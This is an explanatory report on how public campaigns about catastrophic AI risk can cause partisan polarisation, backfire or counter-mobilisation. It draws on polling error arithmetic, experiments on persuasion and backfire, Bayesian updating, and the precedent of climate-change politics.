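# Polarisation and backlash in campaigns about AI risk: how they arise, how polls detect them, and how campaigns avoid astroturfing

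## What can go wrong, and what a poll can measure

Campaigns about AI risk try to convince voters and legislators that advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, and that governments should act before it does. These campaigns can damage their own cause. A warning may make the people it is meant to persuade more resistant, tie the issue to one political party, or draw organised opponents into the debate. People often call all three "polarisation", but they are different events with different causes, and a poll can measure only some of them.

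A national figure can hide such a change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, the same share as in 2023, yet over those three years concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Pew's figures don't link these shifts to a campaign, and establishing whether a campaign caused such a shift is harder than detecting it.

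### The risk and the people who campaign on it

Campaigners use "catastrophic risk" for harms of very different sizes, up to human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most capable models, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A poll respondent who fears an AI catastrophe could have either in mind, so two polls on "catastrophic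 risk" may not be about the same thing.

The campaigners are also a varied group. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six camps. These include the "AI Safety" camp, which believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on the leading laboratories and support from both parties. The "AI Populists" care more about who controls the technology, and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. On the right, "MAGA Populists" have turned against data centres. The main opponents are the "Tech Right", investors and executives who argue that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. Trade associations often side with them. For example, a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists TechNet, a technology industry group, as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. Gage's "Pragmatists" work on the text of bills and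 mostly stay out of campaigns.

The remaining camp, "AI Ethics", is hard to place. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes the reaction to a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training frontier systems. Some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers working to reduce AI's harms to society, who objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. A risk campaign can therefore meet resistance from people who want more regulation.

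The camps also disagree about what counts as failure. The AI Safety camp would count a split between Democrats and Republicans over AI as a failure. According to Gage, a split that puts Democrats on the popular side is close to what the AI Populists want.

### Seven terms that are easy to confuse

A *partisan gap* is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who give it. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans call AI a serious threat, the gap is +15 points. If those shares were reversed, it would be −15. A gap describes opinion at one moment, and it could stay at +15 for ten years without anybody campaigning on the subject, because the two parties attract different kinds of people.

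*Polarisation* happens when groups' opinions move apart over time. If both parties start at 50% and end at 60% and 40%, they have polarised by 20 points, but the national figure stays at 50% as long as the parties are equal in size. The sign of the gap matters when the parties change places. A gap that goes from −10 to +10 has changed by 20 points, although it is equally wide at the start and end, because the parties converged, crossed and moved apart again. Pew's figures on concern followed a similar path.

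*Sorting* happens when opinion lines up more closely with party, either because people change party or because they adopt their party's view, without views becoming more extreme overall. For example, suppose there are 50 voters in each party, and 25 in each are worried about AI. If ten worried Republicans become Democrats and ten unworried Democrats become Republicans, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are now worried. The gap between the parties has gone from 0 to +40 points, although no voter has changed their mind about AI.

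Polarisation can also happen without sorting. On a 0–100 scale of worry, the Democratic average could rise from 60 to 75 and the Republican average could fall from 40 to 25 while everyone stays in the same party and on the same side of the midpoint. A yes-or-no question about worry would show no change.

Political scientists dispute how much this distinction matters. In *Has the American Public Polarized?*, Morris Fiorina counts a group as polarised only if its middle shrinks and its extremes grow, which is a stricter test than a widening gap. By that test he finds that politicians, donors and activists have polarised but the wider public has not. Between 1972 and 2012 the distance between Democratic and Republican activists doubled, from 1.53 to 3.04 units on a seven-point ideological scale. Over the same period, the share of Americans calling themselves moderate hardly moved in two of the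 three survey series he plots and fell by about 8 points in the third. Alan Abramowitz, in a reply titled *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), calls sorting and polarisation two sides of the same phenomenon and says that the link between party and policy views has strengthened among the large majority of the public.

The distinction matters to a campaign because the two need different explanations. If worried people are moving into the Democratic Party over immigration or taxes, the partisan gap on AI will widen whatever the campaign says. Sorting can still do harm. Fiorina notes in *Party Sorting and Democratic Politics* that either party could claim the environment as its issue until the mid-1970s, when a Republican president could support the Clean Air Act, and that Democrats and Republicans held similar views on abortion until the early 1990s. Once the advocates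 on such an issue belonged to one party or the other, he argues, moderation suffered, even where most voters still held views in between. Bristow and colleagues add that sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because they come from the other side.

*Politicisation* concerns the parties' public positions. Suppose 90% of one party's legislators back an AI bill and 10% of the other's do, while 70% of Democratic voters and 68% of Republican voters support it. The question is thoroughly politicised, but the gap among voters is only 2 points. Something like this seems to have happened over regulation in 2026. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, by the Associated Press reporter Riccardi, describes Democratic leaders who see a stark contrast with President Trump's opposition to regulating AI, while David Shor,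 a Democratic data analyst, called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. Shor was addressing a Democratic conference that had reason to like the message. The split between leaders is also incomplete, because some Republicans, notably Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have kept their distance from Trump's position. Voters may also drift apart on a question that no party leader has mentioned.

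*Dislike between parties*, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If partisans rate their own side at 70 and the other at 40, the difference is 30. If the second rating falls to 20, the difference grows to 50, though the two parties could still agree completely about AI. Researchers also calculate this difference for camps on a single issue. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an average difference of about 47 degrees among 1,800 Americans, with the in-group defined as people who share the respondent's position on the issue.

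Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, doubts that the thermometer measures pure feeling, since someone may rate a party low because they disagree with its policies. He also suspects a good deal of cheerleading, which is easy because a low rating has no consequences for the respondent. In a survey of north-eastern states that he cites, about one baseball fan in five objected to a child marrying a fan of the rival team, not much below the share of Americans who object to a marriage across party lines.

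*Backfire* means that a message moves some of its audience away from the view it argues for. Detecting it requires a message test, an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the message or not and then compares their answers. Suppose 50% of Democrats who did not see a warning favour new safety rules, compared with 60% of those who did, while among Republicans support is 40% without the warning and 34% with it. With equal numbers in each party, the average effect is +2 points, so the campaign looks mildly successful even though it lowered Republican support by 6 points. Backfire can also happen without widening the gap between the parties, as it would if the warning lowered support by 5 points in both.

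A test for backfire has to score whether people moved towards or away from the campaign's message. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a different score, which suits a study of moderation. It asked people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI system, and scored movement towards the midpoint of 50 as moderation and movement away from it as reinforcement. Someone who goes from 30 to 20 and someone who goes from 80 to 90 both score −10, but a campaign that wants agreement with the statement would call the second person a success.

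*Counter-mobilisation* is opponents organising, funding or campaigning in response. A campaign might spend $5 million on advertisements and provoke a rival to spend $20 million, while support stays at 52% among both parties' supporters. Opinion polls would not detect this response, but the evidence would be in spending records and the rival's stated reason for existing. Either side can counter-mobilise. Reuters, in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), reports on an industry-backed group that opposes restrictive AI rules and a second group that formed to counter the first. *Backlash* loosely covers both backfire and counter-mobilisation, so the more specific term is better wherever it fits.

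### How much of a change is chance

An ordinary opinion poll can measure only two of these seven, the gap and its change over time, and it does so less precisely than most poll readers assume.

A poll questions only a sample of the public, so its result depends partly on who happened to be in the sample. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error this causes. If a pollster ran the same poll many times while public opinion stayed the same, about two-thirds of the results would fall within one standard error of the true figure. The *margin of error*, which *How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) calls "wiggle room", is a wider band, normally 1.96 standard errors on each side. With a margin of 3 points, 95 of 100 identical surveys should come within 3 points of the true value, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*.

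For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when *p* is 50%, so 50% is the safe assumption for planning. At that value, the standard error for 500 respondents in a party is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

A gap involves two such shares, each with its own sampling error. These errors sometimes cancel and sometimes add up. For independent samples, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two shares' squared standard errors. A change in the gap involves four shares, two from each poll.

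| Quantity, with 500 respondents per party | Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party's share | √(0.25/500) | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| Gap in one poll | √2 × 2.24 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 |
| Change in the gap between two polls | √4 × 2.24 | 4.5 points | ±8.8 |

Suppose the gap is +2 in the spring and +9 in the autumn. The apparent change is 7 points, but with a margin of 8.8, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 16. A change in the gap of less than about 9 points between two ordinary polls of 1,000 people is therefore indistinguishable from chance. Even if opinion had not changed, about one pair of polls in three would show the gap shifting by 4.5 points or more.

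Pew Research Center explains that the margin of error on one candidate's lead over another is about twice the margin on either candidate's share, because both shares come from the same people and overestimating one tends to mean underestimating the other. Democrats and Republicans are separate sets of respondents, so the multiplier for a partisan gap is only 1.4. But the margin being multiplied is larger, because each party makes up half the sample or less.

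Each party often makes up much less than half of a poll's sample. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) counted independents separately, and one question with 1,078 respondents had only 349 Democrats and 306 Republicans. With two polls like that, the margin of error on a change in the gap between the parties would be about 11 points. Pew avoids much of this loss by counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to 1,330 adults and then to 1,320. Even if every respondent belonged to a party and the parties were equal in size, the margin would still be 7.6 points.

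All of this assumes a simple random sample, which almost no poll has. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, which makes results less biased but noisier. The stated margins of error suggest how much noise weighting adds. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives ±3.7 points for 1,012 voters, where a simple random sample would have ±3.1. The Economist/YouGov (2026) gives ±3.6 for 1,568 adults, rather than about ±2.5. If weighting accounts for the difference, the larger survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 740 people. Increasing the 8.8 points in the table by the same proportions gives about 10.5 for the Echelon poll and 12.8 for the YouGov poll.

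Larger samples reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many people. The survey behind Pew's 2026 figure is about as good as public polling on AI gets. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists margins of error, adjusted for weighting, of 2.6 points for 1,826 Democrats and Democratic leaners and 2.8 points for 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners. Combining these gives a margin of 3.8 points for the gap between the parties. The change in that gap between two surveys of this quality, treated as separate samples, has a margin of 5.4 points.

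The margin of error also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, where sampling error alone would predict 5%. He estimates that the real uncertainty is roughly double the reported margin. Some of the extra error comes from late deciders and from guesses about who will vote, which don't affect a survey about AI. Some comes from people who never answer, which can affect such a survey. Pew's cumulative response rate, counting everyone lost since the first invitation to join its panel, was 3%. If a pollster makes the same error in two polls, the measured change will still be about right because the error cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The errors can't be relied on to cancel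 if the wording, method or polling firm changes between the two polls.

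## How people with different starting beliefs respond to a warning

Campaigners worry that a warning about AI will make people who already doubt the danger doubt it more. Researchers have looked for this backfire since the 1940s, mostly with messages about guns, wages, wars and the death penalty, and have rarely found it. More often, doubters and believers both move towards the message but by different amounts, so the gap between them can grow even though neither group has moved away. These results apply to AI only if people treat a warning about AI much as they treat other political arguments.

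### Where the fear of backfire comes from

In a 1944 book on how voters decide, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet mentioned a few "boomerangs", people who resented what they read or heard and moved the other way. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper made the idea famous with a 1979 experiment on 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both.

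The students judged the studies by their conclusions. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the study that didn't, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*. The students also said the evidence had strengthened their original views. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

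Later work supports the finding about judgement. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, work harder to refute them and judge them to be weaker.

The evidence for polarisation is much weaker. Every student saw the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again saw polarisation on the death penalty in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate view to a more extreme one.

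Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against. But these people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned other participants different mixtures of evidence. When the researchers compared the groups, evidence for the death penalty moved people towards it and evidence against it moved them away, whichever side they had started on. The comparison showed no sign of the hardening that participants had reported.

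A second line of research concerns corrections of false claims. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a misleading claim from a politician, either alone or with a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce false beliefs in the ideological group they were aimed at, and in several cases strengthened those beliefs. In the best-known case, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more confident that such weapons had been found.

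Nyhan and Reifler's design had a comparison group, which makes the result harder to dismiss, but later studies have seldom reproduced it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tried 36 versions of the same design on different issues, by Guess and Coppock's count, and found backfire in one. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that months of work on thousands of subjects had produced no consistent evidence of factual backfire. They didn't want to reject the research on *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already likes. People were especially happy to accept a correction that let them contradict the other side.

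Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, adds that Porter and Wood later tested more than fifty corrections without finding a single case of backfire. He thinks it has probably happened somewhere but is far from normal, and cites a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer in support.

A few reports of backfire remain, some from studies of messages similar to those of a risk campaign. Guess and Coppock describe a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting false beliefs about vaccines lowered the stated intention to vaccinate among people already averse to it. A 2015 study of the flu vaccine found the same. They also mention a 2016 study by Jack Zhou, who found that some messages about climate change backfired among Republicans. Scientists warn the public about harm on both subjects, so a campaign on AI shouldn't assume that experiments on the minimum wage rule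 out backfire.

### Three experiments designed to find backfire

The death-penalty experiment was one of three that Guess and Coppock ran. In each, they recorded people's views first so they could examine supporters and opponents of a policy separately. They counted a result as backfire only if a group's average view moved away from the position the evidence supported.

The gun-control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans and began about ten days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented article that favoured gun control, graphs that counted against it, or no evidence. In the minimum-wage experiment, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched two videos. One group watched neutral videos. For the others, both videos supported a higher minimum wage, both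 opposed it, or there was one on each side. The death-penalty experiment gave 686 people two invented research reports each. The finding in each report was that the penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that there was no clear pattern. The last two participant counts come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper that leaves its conclusions unchanged.

The table gives the average change in each group, adjusted for people's backgrounds. A dagger marks a change that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The minimum-wage figures are relative to people who saw one video from each side, and the death-penalty figures give the change per report.

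| Outcome | Evidence for, opponents | Evidence for, supporters | Evidence against, opponents | Evidence against, supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control: index of policy views | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.003 | +0.04 |
| Gun control: share backing stricter laws, in points | +2 | +1 | −3 | −7† |
| Minimum wage: preferred amount | +$0.60 | +$1.40† | −$0.70† | −$1.70† |
| Minimum wage: support for a rise (1–7) | +0.77† | +0.35† | −0.13 | −0.48† |
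| Death penalty: support (1–7) | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33† |
| Death penalty: belief that it cuts crime (1–7) | +0.31† | +0.12 | −0.20† | −0.36† |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 go in the direction of the evidence. The exception is a rise of 0.04 (standard error 0.06) in the gun-control index among supporters who saw evidence against gun control, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The clearest effect in the gun experiment was that supporters of stricter laws lost confidence in those laws after seeing unwelcome evidence, the opposite of what backfire theories predict.

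But only 11 of the 24 estimates are distinguishable from zero. In the gun experiment hardly anything changed, perhaps because people had been hearing about little else for a week, so the absence of backfire there mostly reflects the lack of much response in either direction.

Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that the average for doubters can hide some who became more doubtful, just as a national average can hide backfire in one party. An experiment of this kind can therefore show that backfire happened, but not that it never happens.

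The spread of answers is a partial check. If everybody moved by the same amount, the spread would not change, and in the gun experiment it didn't. In the minimum-wage experiment, however, the standard deviation of people's preferred wage was $4.28 in one of the groups that saw a video from each side, compared with $2.77 among people who saw neutral videos. Backfire could cause this wider spread, but so could everybody moving in the right direction by very different amounts.

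### Moving in parallel, by different amounts

Coppock's book extends the argument to 23 survey experiments. Coppock argues that a persuasive message doesn't move one group towards its position and another away from it, and none of the experiments contradicts this. He concedes that the size of the effect can vary, since large experiments sometimes find a bigger effect in one group than in another.

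The changes in opinion are small. Coppock estimates that a message such as an opinion article or a video advertisement typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of that shift remains after ten days. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank by day 10 and then held steady.

His opening example shows that persuasion can move two groups in the same direction and still leave them further apart. Coppock and two colleagues gave some participants a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then asked all participants to rate the idea on a seven-point scale. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Republicans had liked the flat tax more to begin with, so their larger shift widened the gap between the parties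 by about 0.6 points.

Ten days later, the effect was 80% of its original size among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. On those figures, the extra 0.6 points of disagreement had not shrunk, even though both groups had started to move back towards their earlier views. A campaigner who looked only at the gap would have concluded that the article backfired among Democrats.

### The same warning and two different priors

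A *prior* is what somebody believed, and how strongly, before a message arrived. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why different priors can produce this pattern without anybody reasoning badly. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 5% becomes 1 to 19:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

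The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose two people hear a warning that both consider three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. The first initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is real. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. The second starts at 50%, and his odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Both have tripled their odds, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 45 percentage points to 61.

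The gap can also shrink. If the two had started at 50% and 95%, the same warning would have taken them to 75% and 98%, halving the gap. Someone near either end of the scale needs a lot of evidence to move by many points. When most doubters put a risk near zero, campaigners should therefore expect the undecided to move further than the doubters, and the gap to widen, even if the campaign is working.

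Distrust of the people giving a warning changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose the first person believes that they are trying to make their products sound powerful, and that they would keep quiet about a real danger for fear of being sued. She puts the chance of hearing the warning at 40% if the risk is real and 50% if it isn't. The ratio is now 0.8, so the warning is weak evidence against the risk, and her belief falls from 5% to 4%.

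| Starting belief | Trusts the source (ratio 3) | Thinks the source would warn regardless (ratio 1) | Reads the warning as evidence against (ratio 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 44.4% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 95% | 93.8% |

Ordinary distrust isn't enough to make a warning backfire. Someone who thinks an organisation would issue the same warning whatever the facts won't change her belief when she hears it. Her belief falls only if she is fairly sure that the warning is more likely when the risk isn't real than when it is. Suppose she thinks the source might be honest, and that an honest source would issue the warning 90% of the time if the risk were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. With the figures above for a dishonest source, the warning leaves her belief unchanged if she puts the chance of honesty at one in seven. If she puts it any higher, the warning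 raises her belief.

Experiments may find so little backfire partly because few participants will be certain that an unfamiliar source is misleading them. This suggests that a campaign should look for backfire among people who have already made up their minds about the messenger.

People who move in opposite directions after the same warning aren't necessarily irrational. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio can't diverge in this way, whatever their priors, so people who do must disagree about what the warning is evidence of. That disagreement can be reasonable when they know different things about the source or the subject. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that the two groups in the death-penalty experiment could have become surer of opposite conclusions after an unbiased reading of the same studies. In the paper's model, some people have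 extra information that affects how they interpret the evidence.

The weakness of the Bayesian account is that it places no limit on likelihood ratios, so some choice of ratio will fit any result. The arithmetic shows that a warning can widen the gap between reasonable people and even backfire, but an experiment is needed to find out how many of them react that way.

### What to report besides the gap

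In the example with priors of 5% and 50%, the gap grows from 45 points to 61 if both people trust the source, and to 71 if only the second person does. In the first case the doubter now thinks the risk nearly three times as likely as she did before, while in the second she thinks it less likely. Since the gap widens either way, it can't show whether the message persuaded her. A campaign needs to measure the change among doubters and the change among believers separately, each with its own margin of error and each compared with similar people who didn't see the message.

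Long-running polls show the same pattern on a larger scale. In Pew Research Center's surveys, support for same-sex marriage rose by about 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans between 2001 and 2017. The gap between the parties grew by 11 points, even though support rose in both. Relative to its starting level, support rose more among Republicans (90%) than among Democrats (70%).

The choice of scale can also decide whether a gap appears to widen. In the minimum-wage experiment, the videos in favour raised the preferred wage by 80 cents more among supporters than among opponents, which widened the gap. On the seven-point question, the same videos moved opponents 0.42 points more than supporters, which narrowed it, probably partly because supporters already averaged more than 6 and had little room to rise. Neither difference is quite large enough to rule out chance.

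A widening gap can still be harmful. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book by five political scientists, John Sides considers a message that moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans. He points out that movement that brings the parties together has very different political implications from movement that leaves them further apart, even if the message hasn't backfired with anyone. A campaign that wants support from both parties could persuade everybody a little and still end up with an issue that looks partisan.

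### Belief, policy, action and the messenger

A warning's success can be judged in at least four ways, and the results may differ. People may come to think a catastrophe is more likely, support a law to prevent it, take action themselves, or think better or worse of whoever issued the warning.

The death-penalty experiment measured belief in deterrence separately from support for the penalty. Reading two reports that the penalty cuts crime, instead of two that it increases crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven among supporters and opponents alike. Support for the penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. Opponents became more convinced that the penalty deters crime but mostly still opposed it, which is consistent if they object to it on moral grounds. Similarly, a warning might convince a libertarian that advanced AI is dangerous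 without convincing her that a government agency should license it.

The evidence on corrections is less reassuring than it looks, because Wood and Porter count a correction as backfiring only if it leaves people with less accurate beliefs than those who saw the false claim alone. They set aside studies that find only a change in political preferences. A message could therefore avoid backfiring by their definition and still reduce support for a bill.

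People's willingness to act can also change differently from their other responses to a warning. In the vaccine experiments, the unwelcome effect was on people's stated intention to vaccinate, so a campaign that asked only about beliefs would have missed it. Stated intentions are a weak guide to action, because saying in a survey that you would write to a legislator takes much less effort than writing.

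Feelings towards the messenger are the easiest of the four to misread. Coppock argues that theories of backfire are based on confusing dislike of a message or its messenger with a failure to persuade. In his experiments, people's views moved towards information they disliked much as they moved towards information they liked. If he is right, angry replies to an advertisement are poor evidence that it backfired. The anger could still do damage later, because people who have come to distrust a campaign will treat its next warning as weaker evidence.

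A survey therefore needs separate questions about belief, feeling, policy and action. A single question such as "Are you concerned about AI?" mixes belief with feeling and leaves out the other two.

### What these experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies received a message once, in a survey, from a source they had never heard of, whereas campaigns repeat their messages for months. Guess and Coppock discuss a study by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) that varied the amount of unwelcome information people received and looked for a point at which they stop resisting it and begin to accept it. Small amounts had no detectable effect, while large amounts moved people in the direction of the information. This suggests that repetition helps, but it is weak evidence that running the same frightening advertisement all year would work.

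The more serious omission is that these three experiments don't test how people respond to evidence in a hostile setting. Guess and Coppock concede that people who read sterile summaries of academic studies might behave differently in an argument with an opponent. They speculate that where the two sides routinely insult each other, people may come to distrust anything from the other side, and new evidence could then drive the sides further apart. They left that possibility to future research. A likelihood ratio below 1 seems most plausible in this situation.

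People outside an experiment can also avoid a message. Many prefer entertainment to news, and those who follow the news choose their sources. Sides notes that field experiments, which test messages in natural settings, probably produce smaller effects than surveys. Another of the five critics, Jamie Druckman, found that corrections of people's false beliefs about the other party don't hold up well once competing information arrives. People who hear a warning about AI will hear competing information almost at once if the industry responds.

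The critics also asked why, if people respond to information in parallel, Democrats and Republicans have drifted so far apart on so many issues. Andrew Little suggests that the two groups may be hearing different things, so they could diverge even though each responds sensibly to what it hears. Little also suggests that motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of evidence and seldom reverses it, which would explain both the lack of backfire and the lack of agreement. Druckman similarly argues that a lack of backfire doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

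Eunji Kim offers another explanation, that most persuasive messages now come with signals about which groups support or oppose what. Coppock excludes such signals from his theory because they affect people differently than arguments do. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support for it usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats.

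## How AI risk becomes a party question

The signals Coppock left out of his theory include *party cues*, by which a party's leaders or media show supporters which side is theirs. A warning that would have moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction can divide them once they associate it with one party. Campaigners can influence some of this, for example by choosing their messengers, but they have much less control over the commercial interests of AI companies or the president's views.

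### Climate change and the people who warned about it

Climate change is the obvious precedent, because scientists warned about it and the parties later divided over it. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Democrats and Republicans held much the same beliefs about it. In Gallup's polls, the partisan gap in the share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

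In *Merchants of Doubt*, the best-known explanation of climate scepticism, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that industry groups and conservative think tanks spread false doubts, with help from journalists who wanted their coverage to look balanced. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on Democratic politicians. They compared climate scepticism in nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. Republican scepticism was strongly associated with cues from leading Democrats, and the cues tended to come first.

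The two researchers describe that coverage in a Breakthrough Institute essay, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. Between 1984 and 2014, people who denied the science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles about climate change. References to politicians rose from about a quarter of the coverage around the time of Kyoto to more than half in 2014. Most of these politicians were Democrats, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less often and were less consistent. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, the year after the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change, so many Republican viewers were hearing about the problem from a man they had voted against.

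Timing alone can't show that Democrats caused the scepticism, because politicians talk about climate change most when a treaty or bill is close, which is also when opponents work hardest against it. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views. The experiments on evidence seldom found this kind of backfire, and the difference seems to be who was speaking.

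They concede that organised denial may have influenced Republican office-holders, and an analysis of news stories would miss much of what happens between a lobbyist and a senator. The econometrician Magnus offers another explanation, in which social pressure shapes Americans' opinions on climate change much more than the media do. In his model, even complete Republican control of the media would not reduce concern in Democratic counties. The two accounts are compatible if a few attentive people pick up a party's position and pass it on to their neighbours.

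Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Party cues therefore can't explain every disagreement about science. Where they do shape opinion, news coverage should change first, with politicians, mostly from one party, replacing scientists in the stories. Polls should then show a gap between the parties among people who follow politics closely before it appears among everyone else.

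AI differs from climate change in three ways that matter for polarisation. Cutting emissions can raise energy prices for almost everyone, whereas rules for the most capable AI models would fall directly on a few companies. Some of the people who run those companies have also signed warnings about the risk of extinction from AI, which campaigners can cite. The most prominent party cue on AI has come from a Republican president who opposes regulation, while the clearest cues on climate came from Democrats who wanted action.

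### Ownership and borrowed associations

A party *owns* an issue when voters trust it to handle that issue better than its rival. Ownership can develop without any argument about the facts, because one party talks about a problem and the other avoids it. The first sign usually appears in campaign advertising, when one party's candidates start to mention AI and their opponents change the subject. That party should then take a lead when voters are asked who would handle AI better. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center thought either party could still gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach.

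AI risk can also become partisan through the causes it is associated with. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit this. Someone who hears about job losses, corporate power and human extinction in the same speech may judge all three by their views on the first two.

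Regulation is already a party issue in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports 2022 and 2023 surveys of local policymakers. Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar views of AI's effects, but Republicans were less supportive of regulation and of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. So when the parties differ over remedies but disagree little about the danger, it is an early sign that people are fitting AI into an older argument about government.

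In the same surveys, support for regulation rose in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. A majority of Republican officials now favoured it, and the difference between the parties showed signs of shrinking. The surveys can't isolate the effect of the letter or the statement, since ChatGPT had also become famous by then, but they contain no sign that these early warnings drove Republican officials away.

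### Guns, ozone and the end of expert control

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can control an issue for years, treating it as a technical matter and changing policy in small steps. A disaster, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem can then draw in presidents and party leaders. Policy may change quickly, but the parties also gain a reason to take opposite sides. The early signs are hearings in committees new to the issue and stories by political reporters on what had been a subject for specialists.

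This is awkward for a campaign, which usually aims to draw in people from outside the circle. AI is also an odd fit for the theory, because it never had much of a circle. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators based on a survey and case studies, found broad support from both parties early on, even for the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of party cues, settled coalitions and an obvious institutional home. It also names four possible "partisan triggers": rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, the groups that take part, and the part of government that gets the issue. For example, a commerce committee will probably focus on what a safety rule costs American companies, and a consumer protection committee on whom the rule protects.

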